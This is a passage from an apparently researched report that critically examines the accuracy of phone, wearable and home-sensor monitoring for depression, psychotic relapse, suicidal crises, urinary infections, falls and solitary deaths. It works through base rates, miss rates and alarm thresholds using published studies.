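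Personalisation works better for some people than for others, even when it works on average. *Retrieval-Augmented Personalization with Foundation Models for Wearable Stress Detection* (2026) reports results for 15 people. One version of the system had an average accuracy of 88%, but individual accuracy ranged from 70% to almost 100%. A new user would not know how accurate the system was for her until she had supplied enough labels to check.

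### Who gets the wrong answers

A model can rank people equally well in two groups and still miss far more cases in one of them. Suppose retired people spend an average of 18 hours a day at home if they are well and 20 if they are depressed. For people with jobs outside the home, the averages are 14 and 16. If the spread within each group is two hours, the AUC is 0.76 in both. But if a company flags everyone who spends more than 18 hours at home, these are the results:

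| Group | Miss rate | People without depression whom the system wrongly flags |
|---|---|---|
| Retired people | 16% | 50% |
| People who work outside the home | 84% | 2% |

The system would falsely reassure most of the depressed workers, including anyone who has to keep going to two jobs however low they feel. A study that reported only each group's AUC would show no difference between the groups. Researchers therefore need to report each group's miss rate at the threshold the product will use.

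In one of the more thorough checks of accuracy across groups, Müller and colleagues tested their general model on people grouped by gender, age, education, ethnicity, sexual orientation and urban or rural residence, and on combinations of these. Smaller groups did not have consistently lower AUCs, and only rural residents appeared repeatedly among the worst results. This is only slightly reassuring, because the model was close to guessing for everyone and so had little room to do worse for any particular group. They also did not group people by income.

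More accurate models may show larger differences between groups. *Detecting momentary reward and affect* found that performance varied with demographics and with how severe people's depression and loss of pleasure were. Many studies include too few people from some groups to check for such differences. Only 3.3% of the participants in Xu and colleagues' dataset were Black, even though the researchers had deliberately recruited more students from minority groups. Of the 19 studies that Terhorst and colleagues reviewed, eight recruited students or young adults and only two recruited older adults.

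The same behaviour can mean different things for different people, and collecting more data will not remove the errors this causes. In Meegahapola and colleagues' study, students in Mongolia were at home for 90% of their reports of positive mood but only 67% of their reports of negative mood, so a rule that treats staying at home as a sign of low mood would have been misleading there. Students in the UK were alone for 87% of negative reports and 68% of positive ones, whereas students in China and Denmark were more often alone when their mood was positive. The students reported these circumstances themselves, during the pandemic, so the differences may not reflect lasting national habits. They still show how a model could learn a real pattern in one country and make wrong predictions in another.

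The same problem occurs between neighbours. *PULSE* gives the example of late-night phone use, which may be routine for one person and unusual for another. A quiet day may also mean something different after a busy week than after a month of quiet days. Developers often respond by comparing each person with their own past behaviour. This helps with a night-shift nurse, whose phone use at three in the morning would no longer look unusual. It can fail for a man who was already depressed when he bought his watch, because his baseline would reflect his depression and a system that looked only for changes from that baseline would classify him as healthy.

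## Predicting relapse and suicidal crises, and what an all-clear is worth

Systems that try to predict a relapse of psychosis usually compare a person's recent behaviour with their past behaviour. Psychosis involves losing some contact with reality, for example by hearing voices or holding beliefs that nobody else shares. In a relapse, these symptoms return or worsen enough after a stable period to change the person's care. A warning a week or two ahead could give a clinician time to help. But few patients relapse in any given week, which limits how much anyone can learn from an alarm or an all-clear.

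### How anomaly detection works

Researchers seldom have data on enough relapses to train a model to recognize one. In anomaly detection, they train the model on a person's ordinary days and look for days that differ. As *Smartwatch-Derived Digital Phenotypes Relate to Psychopathology Dimensions* explains, this method assumes that people have stable personal patterns while they are well and that a relapse disrupts those patterns.

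Suppose a man walks 6,000 steps on an average day, with a standard deviation of 2,000, and spends six hours away from home, with a standard deviation of two. On a day with 2,000 steps and two hours out, both features are two standard deviations below his average. If z₁ and z₂ are these deviations (here −2 and −2) and ρ is the correlation between the features, a common measure of how unusual the day was is the Mahalanobis distance:

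d = √[(z₁² + z₂² − 2ρz₁z₂) / (1 − ρ²)]

With a correlation of 0.5, the distance is 2.3. On a day with 2,000 steps and ten hours out, each feature is as far from its average as on the first day, but the distance is 4.0 because he usually walks more when he is out for longer. A system that alerts when the distance exceeds 3 would flag only the second day. But he may have spent the second day driving to see relatives, and the first day may have been the start of a withdrawal from other people.

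*Predicting Early Warning Signs of Psychotic Relapse From Passive Sensing Data* (Adler, Ben-Zeev and colleagues, 2020) applied the same idea to many features at once. The researchers trained a neural network to compress and rebuild each hour of phone data, using only days outside the month before a relapse. Such a network makes larger errors on hours unlike those it was trained on. The researchers measured how far each hour's error was from the usual errors, averaged these distances over each day and flagged days whose average exceeded a threshold set for that person.

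A large distance shows only that a day was unusual. People with psychosis interviewed for *Views of People With Psychosis About Algorithm-Based Relapse Prediction and Data Sharing* expected false alarms from exercise that raised their heart rate or from time at home that had nothing to do with their mental health. One said they slept until about one in the afternoon two or three times a week just to enjoy a break. A personal baseline could account for that habit, but a first holiday or a new job would still look unusual. If the software keeps updating the baseline, it can also miss a slow decline, because each bad week makes the next one look more normal.

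### What the relapse studies found

Measured results for predicting relapse from phone and wristband data are mostly much weaker than the review *Digital Phenotyping for Monitoring Mental Disorders* suggests. It says these data have made it possible to predict relapse "very effectively".

Barnett, Torous and colleagues followed 17 patients for up to three months in an early pilot, *Relapse prediction in schizophrenia through digital phenotyping* (2018). Anomalies in movement and social contact were 71% more frequent in the two weeks before a relapse than at other times. Smyrnis, Theleritis and colleagues report in *Psychotic relapse prediction via biomarker monitoring* (2024) that five of the pilot's patients relapsed and only three of them had enough data to analyse. Patients had an average of 1.8 movement anomalies a month. If anomalies occur at random and the 71% increase applies to movement,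 57% of ordinary two-week periods would contain at least one movement anomaly, compared with 76% of two-week periods before a relapse.

Adler and colleagues had data from 60 patients, of whom 18 relapsed. Their best model flagged a median of 25% of the days in the month before a relapse and 12% of other days. *Digital and Immersive Technologies for Rehabilitation in Complex Psychosis* cites this result as a 108% increase in anomalies, which is correct but doesn't show that the model left most days before a relapse unflagged. Of the 20,137 days in the study, 726 (3.6%) fell in the month before a relapse. If the median rates applied to all the days in the study, about 7% of alarms would be correct. A day the model cleared would have a 3.1% chance of falling in the month before a relapse, hardly lower than the 3.6% for any day.

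The results also varied widely between patients. Specificity ranged from 14% to 96% across the middle half of patients, and at 14% the system would flag six of every seven ordinary days. Adler and colleagues tuned each patient's threshold on some of that patient's own days before a relapse, so the figures don't show how well the system would work for someone with no recorded relapse.

The researchers filled most empty hours with average values, and flagged days had fewer empty hours than the rest, so gaps in the data could hide a patient's decline. Conversation data could also be falsely reassuring. One patient's phone recorded more conversations than usual before all three of her relapses, although clinical notes from the second describe her as having mostly stopped speaking. The software detects any voices near the phone, including other people's.

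Cohen, Naslund and colleagues (2023), in *Relapse prediction in schizophrenia with smartphone digital phenotyping during COVID-19*, followed 76 patients in the United States and India, 20 of whom relapsed. They combined sensor data with survey answers and measures of how much data was missing. Their system raised 188 alarms, of which 13 (7%) came within 30 days of a relapse. The paper reports a sensitivity of 0.6% and a specificity of 99.7%, but these figures count individual readings, about three per person per day. A system can miss most readings before a relapse and still give one useful warning. Even so, those 13 alarms can belong to at most 13 people, so at least seven of the 20 who relapsed had no alarm within 30 days of their relapse.

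*Anomaly detection to predict relapse risk in schizophrenia* (Henson, D'Mello and colleagues, 2021) reports the best figures. Its system raised an alarm only when two kinds of data, such as movement and sleep, were unusual on the same day. Sensitivity was 89% and specificity 75% among 63 patients and 27 healthy volunteers. Judging by the reported counts, 26 patients relapsed and the system missed three of them. Of the 16 false alarms, 11 were for healthy volunteers, many of them students with irregular schedules.

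These are judgments about each person's whole time in the study, which averaged 126 days for patients, so they don't show how long before a relapse the unusual day came. None of the relapses led to a stay in hospital, and most were cases in which a patient's own clinician recorded worse symptoms or increased care.

| Study | Patients who relapsed | What counted as one judgment | Miss rate | Positive predictive value |
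|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henson and colleagues | 26 of 63 | A person over the whole study | 11% | 60% |
| Adler and colleagues | 18 of 60 | A day | 75% | About 7% |
| Cohen and colleagues | 20 of 76 | A reading, about three a day | 99.4% | 7% |

Much of the difference between these miss rates comes from the unit being judged, such as a day or a month. If Adler and colleagues' system flagged 12% of ordinary days, each independently of the others, 98% of ordinary months would contain at least one false alarm. Scoring the system by month would therefore make its sensitivity look excellent and its specificity look terrible.

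Many newer studies apply new algorithms to the same small set of relapses. Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Routine Clustering of Mobile Sensor Data Facilitates Psychotic Relapse Prediction in Schizophrenia*, used data from the same project as Adler and colleagues, with 27 relapses in 20 patients. Their model used four weeks of data, including survey answers, to predict relapse in the following week. On patients left out of training, it scored 0.23 on the F2 measure, compared with 0.04 for random guesses. A system that detected 60% of relapse periods would score 0.23 if about 7% of its alarms were correct. Cohen and colleagues count more than ten relapse studies based on this one dataset, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among as many independent studies would be.

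Smartwatches have not yet predicted relapse reliably. *E-Prevention* recruited 24 patients but could use data from only ten. A later analysis of ten patients, *Relapse prediction using wearable data through convolutional autoencoders and clustering*, reached an AUC of 0.63. About 21% of its records came from relapses, a far higher share than a service would see in ordinary use.

Tsalkitzis, Filntisis and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Driven Anomaly Detection for Psychotic Relapse Using Smartwatches*, tested several models on eight patients. They describe their two models as having "strong predictive power", but the AUCs were 0.51 and 0.52, close to guessing. The models scored higher on the area under the precision-recall curve, with a best of 0.67, but this measure is high by chance when relapse days are common. Smyrnis and colleagues report that random guesses scored 0.68 in an earlier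 analysis from the same project, though on different test data.

### Suicidal thoughts and attempts

Passive data might help to predict suicidal crises because people in distress don't always answer questions. *Examining Passively Collected Smartphone-Based Data in the Days Prior to Psychiatric Hospitalization* describes two people who both answered fewer surveys in the days before they entered hospital. Two cases can't show how common this is, but a system that relied only on surveys would have had less information about these two people as their risk rose.

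When people do complete self-reports, their answers have usually predicted more than the sensor data. *A systematic review on passive sensing for the prediction of suicidal thoughts* (Büscher, Winkler and colleagues, 2024) found 11 prediction studies. Four of them tested whether passive data improved on self-reports, and in three of those it did not.

In *Ecological Momentary Assessments and Passive Sensing*, Czyz and colleagues followed 102 young adults for eight weeks after an emergency department visit for acute suicidality. Sleep, steps and heart rate predicted the next day's suicidal thoughts with an AUC of 0.56. Brief self-reports reached 0.84, with or without the wearable data. In a study of 2,459 first-year doctors, a model that used only daily mood ratings missed 30% of those with suicidal thoughts. Adding wearable data raised the miss rate to 33% and lowered specificity from 73%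 to 69%. Extra data can make a model worse if it fits chance patterns in them.

The exception was a study of 25 hospital patients that measured the skin's electrical activity, which rises with arousal. Adding this measure improved seven of eight models of how severe suicidal thoughts were, but worsened seven of eight models of whether patients had them.

These comparisons somewhat favour self-reports because the reference label is usually another self-report, in which people can hide the same thoughts. Recorded events are a fairer test, but only one of the 11 studies used them. In that study, Barrigón and colleagues monitored the phones of 225 outpatients with a history of suicidal thoughts or attempts. Their model predicted attempts and psychiatric emergency visits within a week with an AUC of 0.78. Büscher and colleagues rated the analysis at high risk of bias and did not count it among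 the three studies that had tested a model on separate data.

*Using Smartphone GPS Data to Detect the Risk of Adolescent Suicidal Thoughts* also used recorded events, in 186 high-risk adolescents over six months. When participants spent more time at home in a week than their own average, the odds of an attempt, emergency visit or psychiatric admission the following week were about twice as high. This is useful information about risk, but if an event followed 1% of other weeks, it would follow only about 2% of these. About 98% of alarms based on time at home alone would then be false, and most events could still follow weeks without extra time at home.

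### The arithmetic of rare events

The same difficulty affects much better models. Suppose a service judges 10,000 person-weeks, and a relapse follows 100 of them. This 1% rate is realistic for recently ill patients, since Zhou and colleagues recorded 27 relapses in about 2,630 person-weeks. A system with 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity would give these results:

| | Relapse follows | No relapse follows | Total |
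|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 60 | 990 | 1,050 |
| All-clear | 40 | 8,910 | 8,950 |

Only 6% of the alarms are correct. A clinic with 200 such patients would receive about 20 false alarms and one correct alarm a week. A patient who stayed well all year would set off about five false alarms.

The all-clears are wrong far less often, only 0.4% of the time (the false omission rate). This is weak evidence that the system is good, because a program that ignored the data and cleared everyone would be wrong only 1% of the time. The system also gives an all-clear before 40% of relapses (the miss rate).

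An all-clear from this system does carry some information. It lowers the chance of relapse from 1% to just under half of one percent. The general rule is:

odds after an all-clear = odds before × (miss rate ÷ specificity)

The multiplier here is 0.40 ÷ 0.90 = 0.44. A multiplier of 1 would mean the all-clear was worthless. The multiplier is a better guide than the share of all-clears that are correct, because that share depends heavily on how rare the event is.

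At the median rates in Adler and colleagues' study, an all-clear multiplies the odds of relapse by 0.85. For the readings in Cohen and colleagues' study, the multiplier is 0.997, so an all-clear left the odds practically unchanged. For the people in Henson and colleagues' study, it is 0.15, which would be valuable if it held for weekly judgments. But that figure covers months at a time, so a family cannot use it to judge the current week.

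### Choosing the threshold

The table shows the example model's misses and false alarms at four thresholds, assuming that its scores are normally distributed, with the same spread before relapses and at other times.

| Specificity | Relapses detected | Relapses missed | False alarms | Correct alarms | Correct all-clears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94 | 6 | 4,950 | 2% | 99.9% |
| 80% | 76 | 24 | 1,980 | 4% | 99.7% |
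| 90% | 60 | 40 | 990 | 6% | 99.6% |
| 99% | 21 | 79 | 99 | 18% | 99.2% |

Missed relapses rise from 6 in the first row to 79 in the last, but the share of all-clears that are correct (last column) falls by less than one percentage point. That share alone therefore barely shows the increase in missed relapses.

The right row depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Lowering specificity from 99% to 90% detects 39 more relapses and adds 891 false alarms, or 23 for each extra relapse. This is worthwhile if missing a relapse does more than 23 times as much harm as a false alarm. Going from 90% to 80% costs about 62 false alarms per extra relapse, and going from 80% to 50% costs 165. For a single judgment, the system should raise an alarm when:

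chance of relapse > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should alert at any chance above about 2%. That ratio depends on what happens after an alarm. A friendly text message does little harm if nothing is wrong, but an unnecessary change of medication can do real harm, so a threshold that suits one may not suit the other.

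The relapse studies set their thresholds in other ways. Cohen and colleagues flagged results with a p-value of 0.005 or less, as a compromise between two statistical conventions. Adler and colleagues chose thresholds that gave the highest ratio of the detection rate to the false alarm rate, partly to avoid overburdening clinicians. By that standard, the last row of the table would rank first, although it misses 79 of 100 relapses. Zhou and colleagues used the F2 measure, which does weigh misses against false alarms, but counts one miss as equal to four false alarms. They describe this as slightly prioritising detection, and many families would probably give a missed relapse more weight.

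Combining two models involves the same choice between missing relapses and raising false alarms. Tsalkitzis and colleagues compared rules that give a high score when either of two models scores a day as abnormal, or only when both do. Suppose two models each have 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity and make independent errors. Across 100 relapses and 9,900 cases without relapse, an "either" rule would miss 16 relapses and raise 1,881 false alarms, while a "both" rule would miss 64 and raise 99. In the study's own test, every combination had an AUC of 0.50 or 0.51, so the scores barely separated relapse days from other days, and changing the rule or the threshold cannot fix that.

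### Why a few relapses cannot give a miss rate

A study needs many relapses to measure how often a system misses one. If a system misses three of ten, the observed miss rate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 7% to 65%. The result is therefore compatible with a system that misses one relapse in 14 and with one that misses two in three. Even if the system missed none of the ten, the interval would extend up to 31%.

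Thousands of days of data help to estimate specificity, because most days are relapse-free, but a precise estimate of the miss rate requires many relapses. In Henson and colleagues' study, three misses among 26 relapsed patients give a confidence interval of 2% to 30% for the miss rate.

Researchers would need to observe about 320 relapses to measure a miss rate of 30% to within five percentage points. Smyrnis and colleagues cite a study that recorded 751 relapses in 3,980 participant-years, or 0.19 per person per year. At that rate, observing 320 relapses would take about 1,700 participant-years. At the 1% weekly rate in the example, it would still take about 600.

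Most studies are far smaller than that. *A systematic review of passive data for remote monitoring in psychosis* (Bladon, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) covered 203 studies with a median of 36 participants with psychosis or schizophrenia. More than half collected passive data for less than seven days, and only two for more than a year. Many of these studies had other aims, but even researchers who followed 36 people for a full year could expect only about seven relapses. *Using Passive Sensing to Predict Psychosis Relapse* describes CONNECT, a multi-centre UK study intended to develop and test an algorithm that combines surveys with phone and wearable data. According to that paper, about half of people relapse within three years of recovering from a first episode, so observing 320 relapses would require following about 640 such people for three years.

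A large sample can still give the wrong miss rate if the people most likely to relapse don't take part. *Wearables in Schizophrenia* describes a study of 40 patients in which only one relapsed, possibly because less stable patients had declined to join. Researchers can also fail to notice a relapse. Cohen and colleagues looked for relapses through monthly interviews and medical records, and acknowledge that some participants may have relapsed between interviews without reporting it. The researchers would have counted an alarm before such a relapse as false and an all-clear as correct.

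## Detecting illness, falls and danger in the home

An infection or a fall usually leaves firmer evidence than a change in mood. A laboratory can test urine for infection, and a care worker or a camera can confirm a fall. Researchers who monitor homes therefore often have better reference labels than those who study depression. But they have few events to learn from, and the person at risk may be unable to tell anyone what is wrong.

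### Urinary infections in people with dementia

Urinary infections are common in old age and can lead to sepsis. People with dementia may not report the symptoms, so doctors sometimes discover an infection only when the patient needs hospital care. Capstick, Palermo and colleagues (2024), in *Digital remote monitoring for screening and early detection of urinary tract infections*, tested whether sensors in the home could flag possible infections earlier. They collected 27,828 person-days of data from 117 people. Motion sensors counted activity in each room, and a sleep mat recorded heart rate, breathing and waking at night. The researchers computed features such as bathroom visits at night from these data, and added each person's number of previous infections. A logistic regression calculated a risk score from three days of features at a time.

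When tested on people left out of its training data, the model flagged 65.3% of days with an infection (its sensitivity) and wrongly flagged 29.1% of days without one (a specificity of 70.9%).

These figures are based on much less data than the 27,828 days suggest. Clinicians had results for 258 urine samples from 64 people, and 81 of the samples were positive. The researchers assumed that each result held for the three days before and after it, which gave them 1,752 labelled days. Only 358 of these fell in the test period, and about 24% of those were days with an infection, which is about a dozen infections at seven days each. The published confidence interval for sensitivity (64.3% to 66.2%) is very narrow because it comes from retraining the model on resampled training data, and it doesn't reflect how few infections were in the test.

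The way the team collected samples could also have led it to undercount missed infections. Staff checked some people for symptoms because an earlier algorithm had flagged them. If neither the algorithm nor anyone else suspected an infection, the person might never have had a urine test, and the infection would not have been counted as missed.

Unusually, the model did worse on later days from people in its training data (a sensitivity of 54.5%) than on people who were not in that data. Capstick and colleagues suggest that some people had an infection in the training period and none in the test period, or the reverse. A model that had learned to associate a person with one answer would then be wrong in the test period. Learning to identify individuals usually inflates a model's published accuracy, but here it probably lowered the model's accuracy.

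Sensitivity was 64.4% both two and four days before the urine sample. Signs of infection may appear early, but the model may also be partly identifying people who are prone to infections, because the number of previous infections was among its most important features and rarely changes in two days. Knowing who is prone to infections helps in choosing whom to monitor, but it doesn't show when to act.

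### What the green, amber and red alerts leave out

To make the scores easier to use, the researchers labelled those up to 30% green, those above 80% red and the rest amber. Sensitivity then rose to 74.7% and specificity to 87.9%, but these figures exclude the amber days. When the researchers applied the system to everyone's data from October to December 2022, the average person received 0.25 green, 0.69 amber and 0.06 red alerts a day, so the result was unclear on about seven days in ten.

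If days with an infection were amber as often as other days, then of 100 such days, 69 would be amber, 23 red and eight green. The sensitivity of 74.7% excludes the amber days and is the share of the remaining days that were red (about 23 of 31). A team that acted only on red would catch 23 of the 100 infection days. Acting on amber as well would reduce the missed days to eight, but the team would have to check each person on three days out of four.

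Capstick and colleagues don't report how often green was wrong, but their other figures imply it. They report that 77.0% of red alerts were correct. If π is the share of green and red days with an infection, then:

0.770 = 0.747π ÷ [0.747π + 0.121(1 − π)], so π ≈ 0.35

false omission rate = 0.253π ÷ [0.253π + 0.879(1 − π)] ≈ 0.135

By this derivation, roughly 13% to 14% of green days in this sample belonged to someone with an infection, so a carer who relied on green would have been wrong about one time in seven. The result is approximate because the published figures are averages over ten runs.

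Infections were unusually common in the sample because staff mostly test people they are already worried about. If only 5% of green and red days involved an infection, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, about 1.5% of greens would be wrong and only a quarter of reds would be right. At either infection rate, green multiplies the odds of infection by 0.29. That would help rule out infection if it proved reliable, but the system missed 25% of infected days outside amber in the test data, which came from the following weeks, compared with under 2% in the data the researchers used to choose the thresholds.

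### Other monitoring of people with dementia

Anomaly detection can be trained without urine test results. Bijlani, Nilforooshan and Kouchaki (2022), in *An Unsupervised Data-Driven Anomaly Detection Approach for Adverse Health Conditions*, applied it to motion-sensor data from 15 households in Minder, a UK programme that monitors people with dementia at home. Their method divides a household's record into blocks of days and identifies blocks that differ from most of the others. A simpler version that compares each block only with its closest match could miss a second infection because it resembled the first.

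The method detected 84.3% of urinary infections and hospital stays. It raised alerts on 5.1% of days, or about 32 alerts per household over roughly 21 months. If a household had three such events in that time and each set off one alert, the other 29 alerts would be false. Some hospital stays may have been easy to detect because a person's absence changes the data even without any earlier sign of illness.

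Alerts can create a lot of work. David, Kolanko and colleagues (2023, *Remote Monitoring of Physiology in People Living With Dementia*) followed 82 people in the same programme who measured their own blood pressure, temperature, weight and oxygen level. Depending on the criteria, the measurements generated between 0.066 and 0.233 alerts per person per day, so a service with 200 such people would have to handle 13 to 47 alerts a day. These data were not collected passively, but passive monitoring creates a similar staffing problem.

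The typical participant took at least one measurement on 56% of days and a complete set on 14%, so on many of the days without an alert, the participant had measured nothing.

### Staged falls and real falls

About half of older people who fall cannot get up without help, even when they are not injured. A long time on the floor can cause dehydration and muscle damage. Call alarms only partly solve this. *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system* (Aziz, Klenk and colleagues, 2017) cites a study in which nearly 80% of older people who had a call alarm did not use it after a fall. An automatic detector could help someone who is confused or unconscious.

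*Effectiveness of a Smartwatch App in Detecting Induced Falls* (Brew, Faux and Blanchard, 2022) describes an app that detects a fall in three phases. The watch's accelerometer records less than the normal force of gravity as the wearer falls, a sharp spike at impact, and then a period of near stillness. The app reports a fall if all three phases cross their thresholds. It might therefore miss someone who slides slowly down a wall, because the first phase is too weak, or someone who struggles to get up, because they don't stay still enough for the third.

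Researchers tested a smartwatch fall-detection app by pushing 22 healthy volunteers, aged 18 to 52, onto crash mats and comparing the app's reports with video. The app detected 174 of 226 falls, so it missed 23%. The paper gives a "false-negative rate" of 16.4%, but that is the false omission rate, the share of the app's "no fall" results that were wrong. When volunteers fell sideways, the app detected about 93% of falls towards the wrist with the watch and 76% of falls the other way.

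The test conditions favoured the app. The researchers adjusted its settings to each volunteer during practice falls, which would be unsafe for a frail 85-year-old. Nearly half of the test events were falls, so 98% of the alarms were correct, a far higher share than a wearer could expect in daily life. The app's maker supplied the algorithm and is listed among the authors' affiliations.

Real falls are harder to detect than staged ones because people try to regain their balance or break the fall, while volunteers expect to land on a mat. Aziz and colleagues describe two earlier tests outside the laboratory. In one, Bagalà and colleagues ran 13 algorithms on recordings of 29 real falls. In the other, Lipsitz and colleagues had nursing-home residents wear a detector as a pendant for six months.

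| Test | Falls detected | Miss rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch app, staged falls (Brew and colleagues) | 174 of 226 | 23% | 3 during the sessions |
| 13 algorithms, real falls (Bagalà and colleagues) | 57% on average | 43% on average | 3 to 85 in a day |
| Pendant, real falls (Lipsitz and colleagues) | 17 of 89 | 81% | 111 in six months |
| Waist or chest sensor, real falls (Aziz and colleagues) | 8 of 10 | 20% | 36 in about 386 hours |

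Many of the algorithms that Bagalà and colleagues tested had performed almost perfectly on staged falls, and some designs in laboratory studies had reached a sensitivity of 100%. The pendant is a particularly clear case of false reassurance because it missed about four falls for every one it reported, and each time the lack of an alert implied that the wearer was fine.

Aziz and colleagues trained a model on staged falls by ten young adults, then tested it on 19 older people. Nine lived in a care home, and ten were hospital patients with progressive supranuclear palsy, a brain disease that affects balance. The model detected eight of the ten falls, which is encouraging, but with so few falls the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from 3% to 56%. Both missed falls happened to the same patient, so the model may have been poorly suited to the way that person fell.

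The reference labels may also have made the model seem more accurate than it was. At the hospital, patients or relatives reported most of the falls, and engineers confirmed them by inspecting the sensor signals. A soft fall that left little trace in the signal would have been harder for the model to detect and for the engineers to confirm.

The specificity was 99.9%, but false alarms were still frequent because the software makes a judgment every second, or about 50,000 times in a 14-hour day. Even a specificity of 99.99% would allow about five false alarms a day. The measured rates were lower, equivalent to about two a day for the hospital patients and two every three days for the care-home residents. At the care-home rate, someone who fell once a year would set off about 240 false alarms per fall.

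A wearable detector can detect a fall only while the person is wearing it. In the care home, researchers put the sensors on residents each morning and took them off before bedtime for charging, so the sensors would have missed a fall on the way to the bathroom at night. Staff also removed the waist sensor from several residents who found it uncomfortable.

Sensors fixed to the room avoid this problem. A Chinese news report, *智能门锁、用水检测预警 科技助力守护老人居家安全* (冀, 2026), describes a Nanjing neighbourhood that installed radar devices for 87 older people living alone and has since helped three who had fallen. In one case, the device sent an alert and staff arrived within minutes to find the person on the bathroom floor, unable to stand. However, we cannot tell from the number of rescues how many falls the radar missed.

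### How inactivity alarms work

An inactivity alarm may reveal a fall that no detector reports, because the person stops moving around and using things in the home. The alarm restarts a timer whenever a sensor records a sign of life, such as movement, an opened door or a change in electricity use, and sends an alert if the timer reaches a limit.

The inactivity limit determines how long someone may wait for help. Suppose a woman boils her kettle at 8 a.m. on Monday and falls at 10 a.m. With a 24-hour limit, the alert goes out at 8 a.m. on Tuesday, when she has been on the floor for 22 hours. With a 50-hour limit, it goes out at 10 a.m. on Wednesday, after 48 hours. Until then, her family receives no alert, just as on any other day, because the absence of an alert means only that the system detected some activity within the past day or two.

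Shorter inactivity limits bring help sooner but cause more false alarms. *Understanding Smart Home Sensor Data for Ageing in Place* (van Kasteren, Bradford and colleagues, 2017) summarises a three-month UK pilot by Sixsmith of a system that looked for unusual movement as well as a lack of it. The system automatically rang the resident first, then a carer if nobody answered. Of its 61 alerts, 46 were false. Residents accepted a few false alarms, but repeated ones felt intrusive and made them lose faith in the system.

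Many alerts occur because the person is away from home. In Shanghai's Putuo district, according to 冀, a call centre receives an alert if an older person's home uses less than ten litres of water in a day. Staff recently dealt with 953 alerts in a month. The main reasons were travel, stays with children and urgent hospital admissions. The hospital admissions were real emergencies, but someone had already dealt with them.

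Hefei monitors more than 13,100 older people, sending a first alert if the front door has not opened for 24 hours and a more serious one after 48. 冀 reports that a 48-hour alert led staff to the home of a woman who had not answered her phone. She was already in hospital with a lung complaint. The alert had correctly detected a change in her life, but it came too late to help her get to hospital, and the door sensor could not show whether she was at home.

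An alarm that goes off after a set time without sensor activity can suit one person and be wrong for another. Van Kasteren and colleagues compared sensor data and interviews for three Australians living alone. One man had lunch at the same restaurant from Monday to Saturday, so an unexpected silence of a few hours might be significant. One woman was often out all day and sometimes away for two weeks, so an alarm set to 24 hours would often go off needlessly. Routines also changed with the weather. Another woman's bathroom sensor fired an average of 37 times on the hottest days and 20 times on the coldest.

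These differences support setting personal limits, as the Korea Institute for Health and Social Affairs' *사물인터넷을 활용한 독거노인 고독사 예방* (2018) recommended for South Korea's national alert service, which covered about 84,000 people in 2016. A more recent attempt, Aman, Kumari and colleagues' *Routine-Deviation Detection in Smart-Home Sensor Networks Using GRU Prediction* (2026), trains a neural network to predict each resident's day from the previous three and flags days that differ from the prediction. Residents differed in which part of the home had the most predictable routine. But the study had 28 days of data from four people, with no recorded emergencies, so it cannot show how often the method would miss one. A month is also too short to learn how someone's habits change in winter.

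### When a house looks occupied by someone who is well

False alarms are easy to count because someone answers the phone. But if the system fails to raise an alarm because something other than the resident keeps resetting the timer, the error may leave no record.

One of the women in van Kasteren and colleagues' study kept her television on all day because the voices made her feel that somebody was with her. The researchers' software recorded only whether each appliance was in use. If she had collapsed beside the television, the software would still have recorded it as in use. A rule that looks for changes in power might do better, but some televisions draw more or less power depending on the picture.

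A lamp on a timer is worse for such a rule, because if it switches on at dusk and off at eleven, the plug records two changes every day and an alarm with a 24-hour limit will never go off. A fridge on the same plug would have a similar effect because its compressor switches on and off. A cat walking through the living room can also keep a motion-sensor alarm from going off. A dripping tap can stop a water alarm. Putuo's limit of ten litres a day is about seven millilitres a minute, or roughly two drops a second, so a faster leak would prevent the alert for as long as it lasted.

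Daylight changes a light sensor's readings even when nobody is moving about. If a system sends an alert only when both electricity use and brightness stay the same, daylight through an open curtain could reset the timer every morning. If it sends an alert when either does, someone watching television in a dim room could cause false alarms. Developers can reduce the effect of daylight by filtering out slow changes in brightness, but they need to test the filter in homes where they know that nobody was moving about.

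Using a kettle is a better sign of life than a television being on, because somebody has to fill the kettle and switch it on. Seoul's Guro district chose the bathroom light switch for a project covering 111 households, according to Asia Business Daily's *Guro District Launches IoT Bathroom Light Switch ‘Care-On’ Project*. This probably reduces false signs of life, though a resident who uses the bathroom in daylight may leave no trace. In *Feasibility of Using Smart-Plug Television Data for Lifestyle Monitoring in Older Adults*, Mathunjwa, Maiti and colleagues describe the use of smart-plug data from televisions as largely unexplored.

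Cleaning the data can also remove warning signs. Van Kasteren and colleagues replaced extremely high readings with the average because failing batteries and visitors could cause them. Repeated trips to the bathroom in one night might also produce an extreme reading, and the same rule would make that night look ordinary.

### Smart plugs and solitary deaths in South Korea

South Korea has used inactivity alarms widely because many people there die alone and are not found for some time. A health ministry survey counted 3,924 solitary deaths in 2024, up 7.2% from 2023, according to Financial News' *Half of Solitary Deaths Involve Men in Their 50s and 60s* (2025).

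In October 2020, Seoul began installing smart plugs in the homes of middle-aged and older people living alone. The plugs measure electricity use and room brightness, and send a signal to a local welfare officer if neither changes for a set period of 24 to 50 hours. The officer telephones or visits. Asia Business Daily's *Seoul City Expands Installation of 'Smart Plugs' to 2,000 Households* reports that 2,709 households had plugs after about 16 months. In that time the plugs sent 46,974 signals, of which staff judged 154 to be real emergencies.

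Officers found about one emergency for every 305 signals, or 0.3%. Several signals may have come from the same emergency, so the share of useful signals could be somewhat higher. Across the city, officers received almost 100 signals a day and found an emergency about once every three days. Aju Daily reports that most of the emergencies involved people who could not move by themselves or who were addicted to alcohol. For them, the visits may well have justified the false alarms. But officers may respond more slowly after hundreds of false alarms.

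Most people at risk in Seoul had no smart plug. The city planned to add plugs in about 2,000 households, giving priority to the 36,265 it considered at high risk. Even if every plug, old and new, had gone to this group, they would have covered about 13% of it. Local governments are still expanding such schemes. OECD's *Siheung City Deploys AI and IoT to Prevent Solitary Deaths* (2026) describes how the city added door sensors and smart plugs to an AI-based monitoring service.

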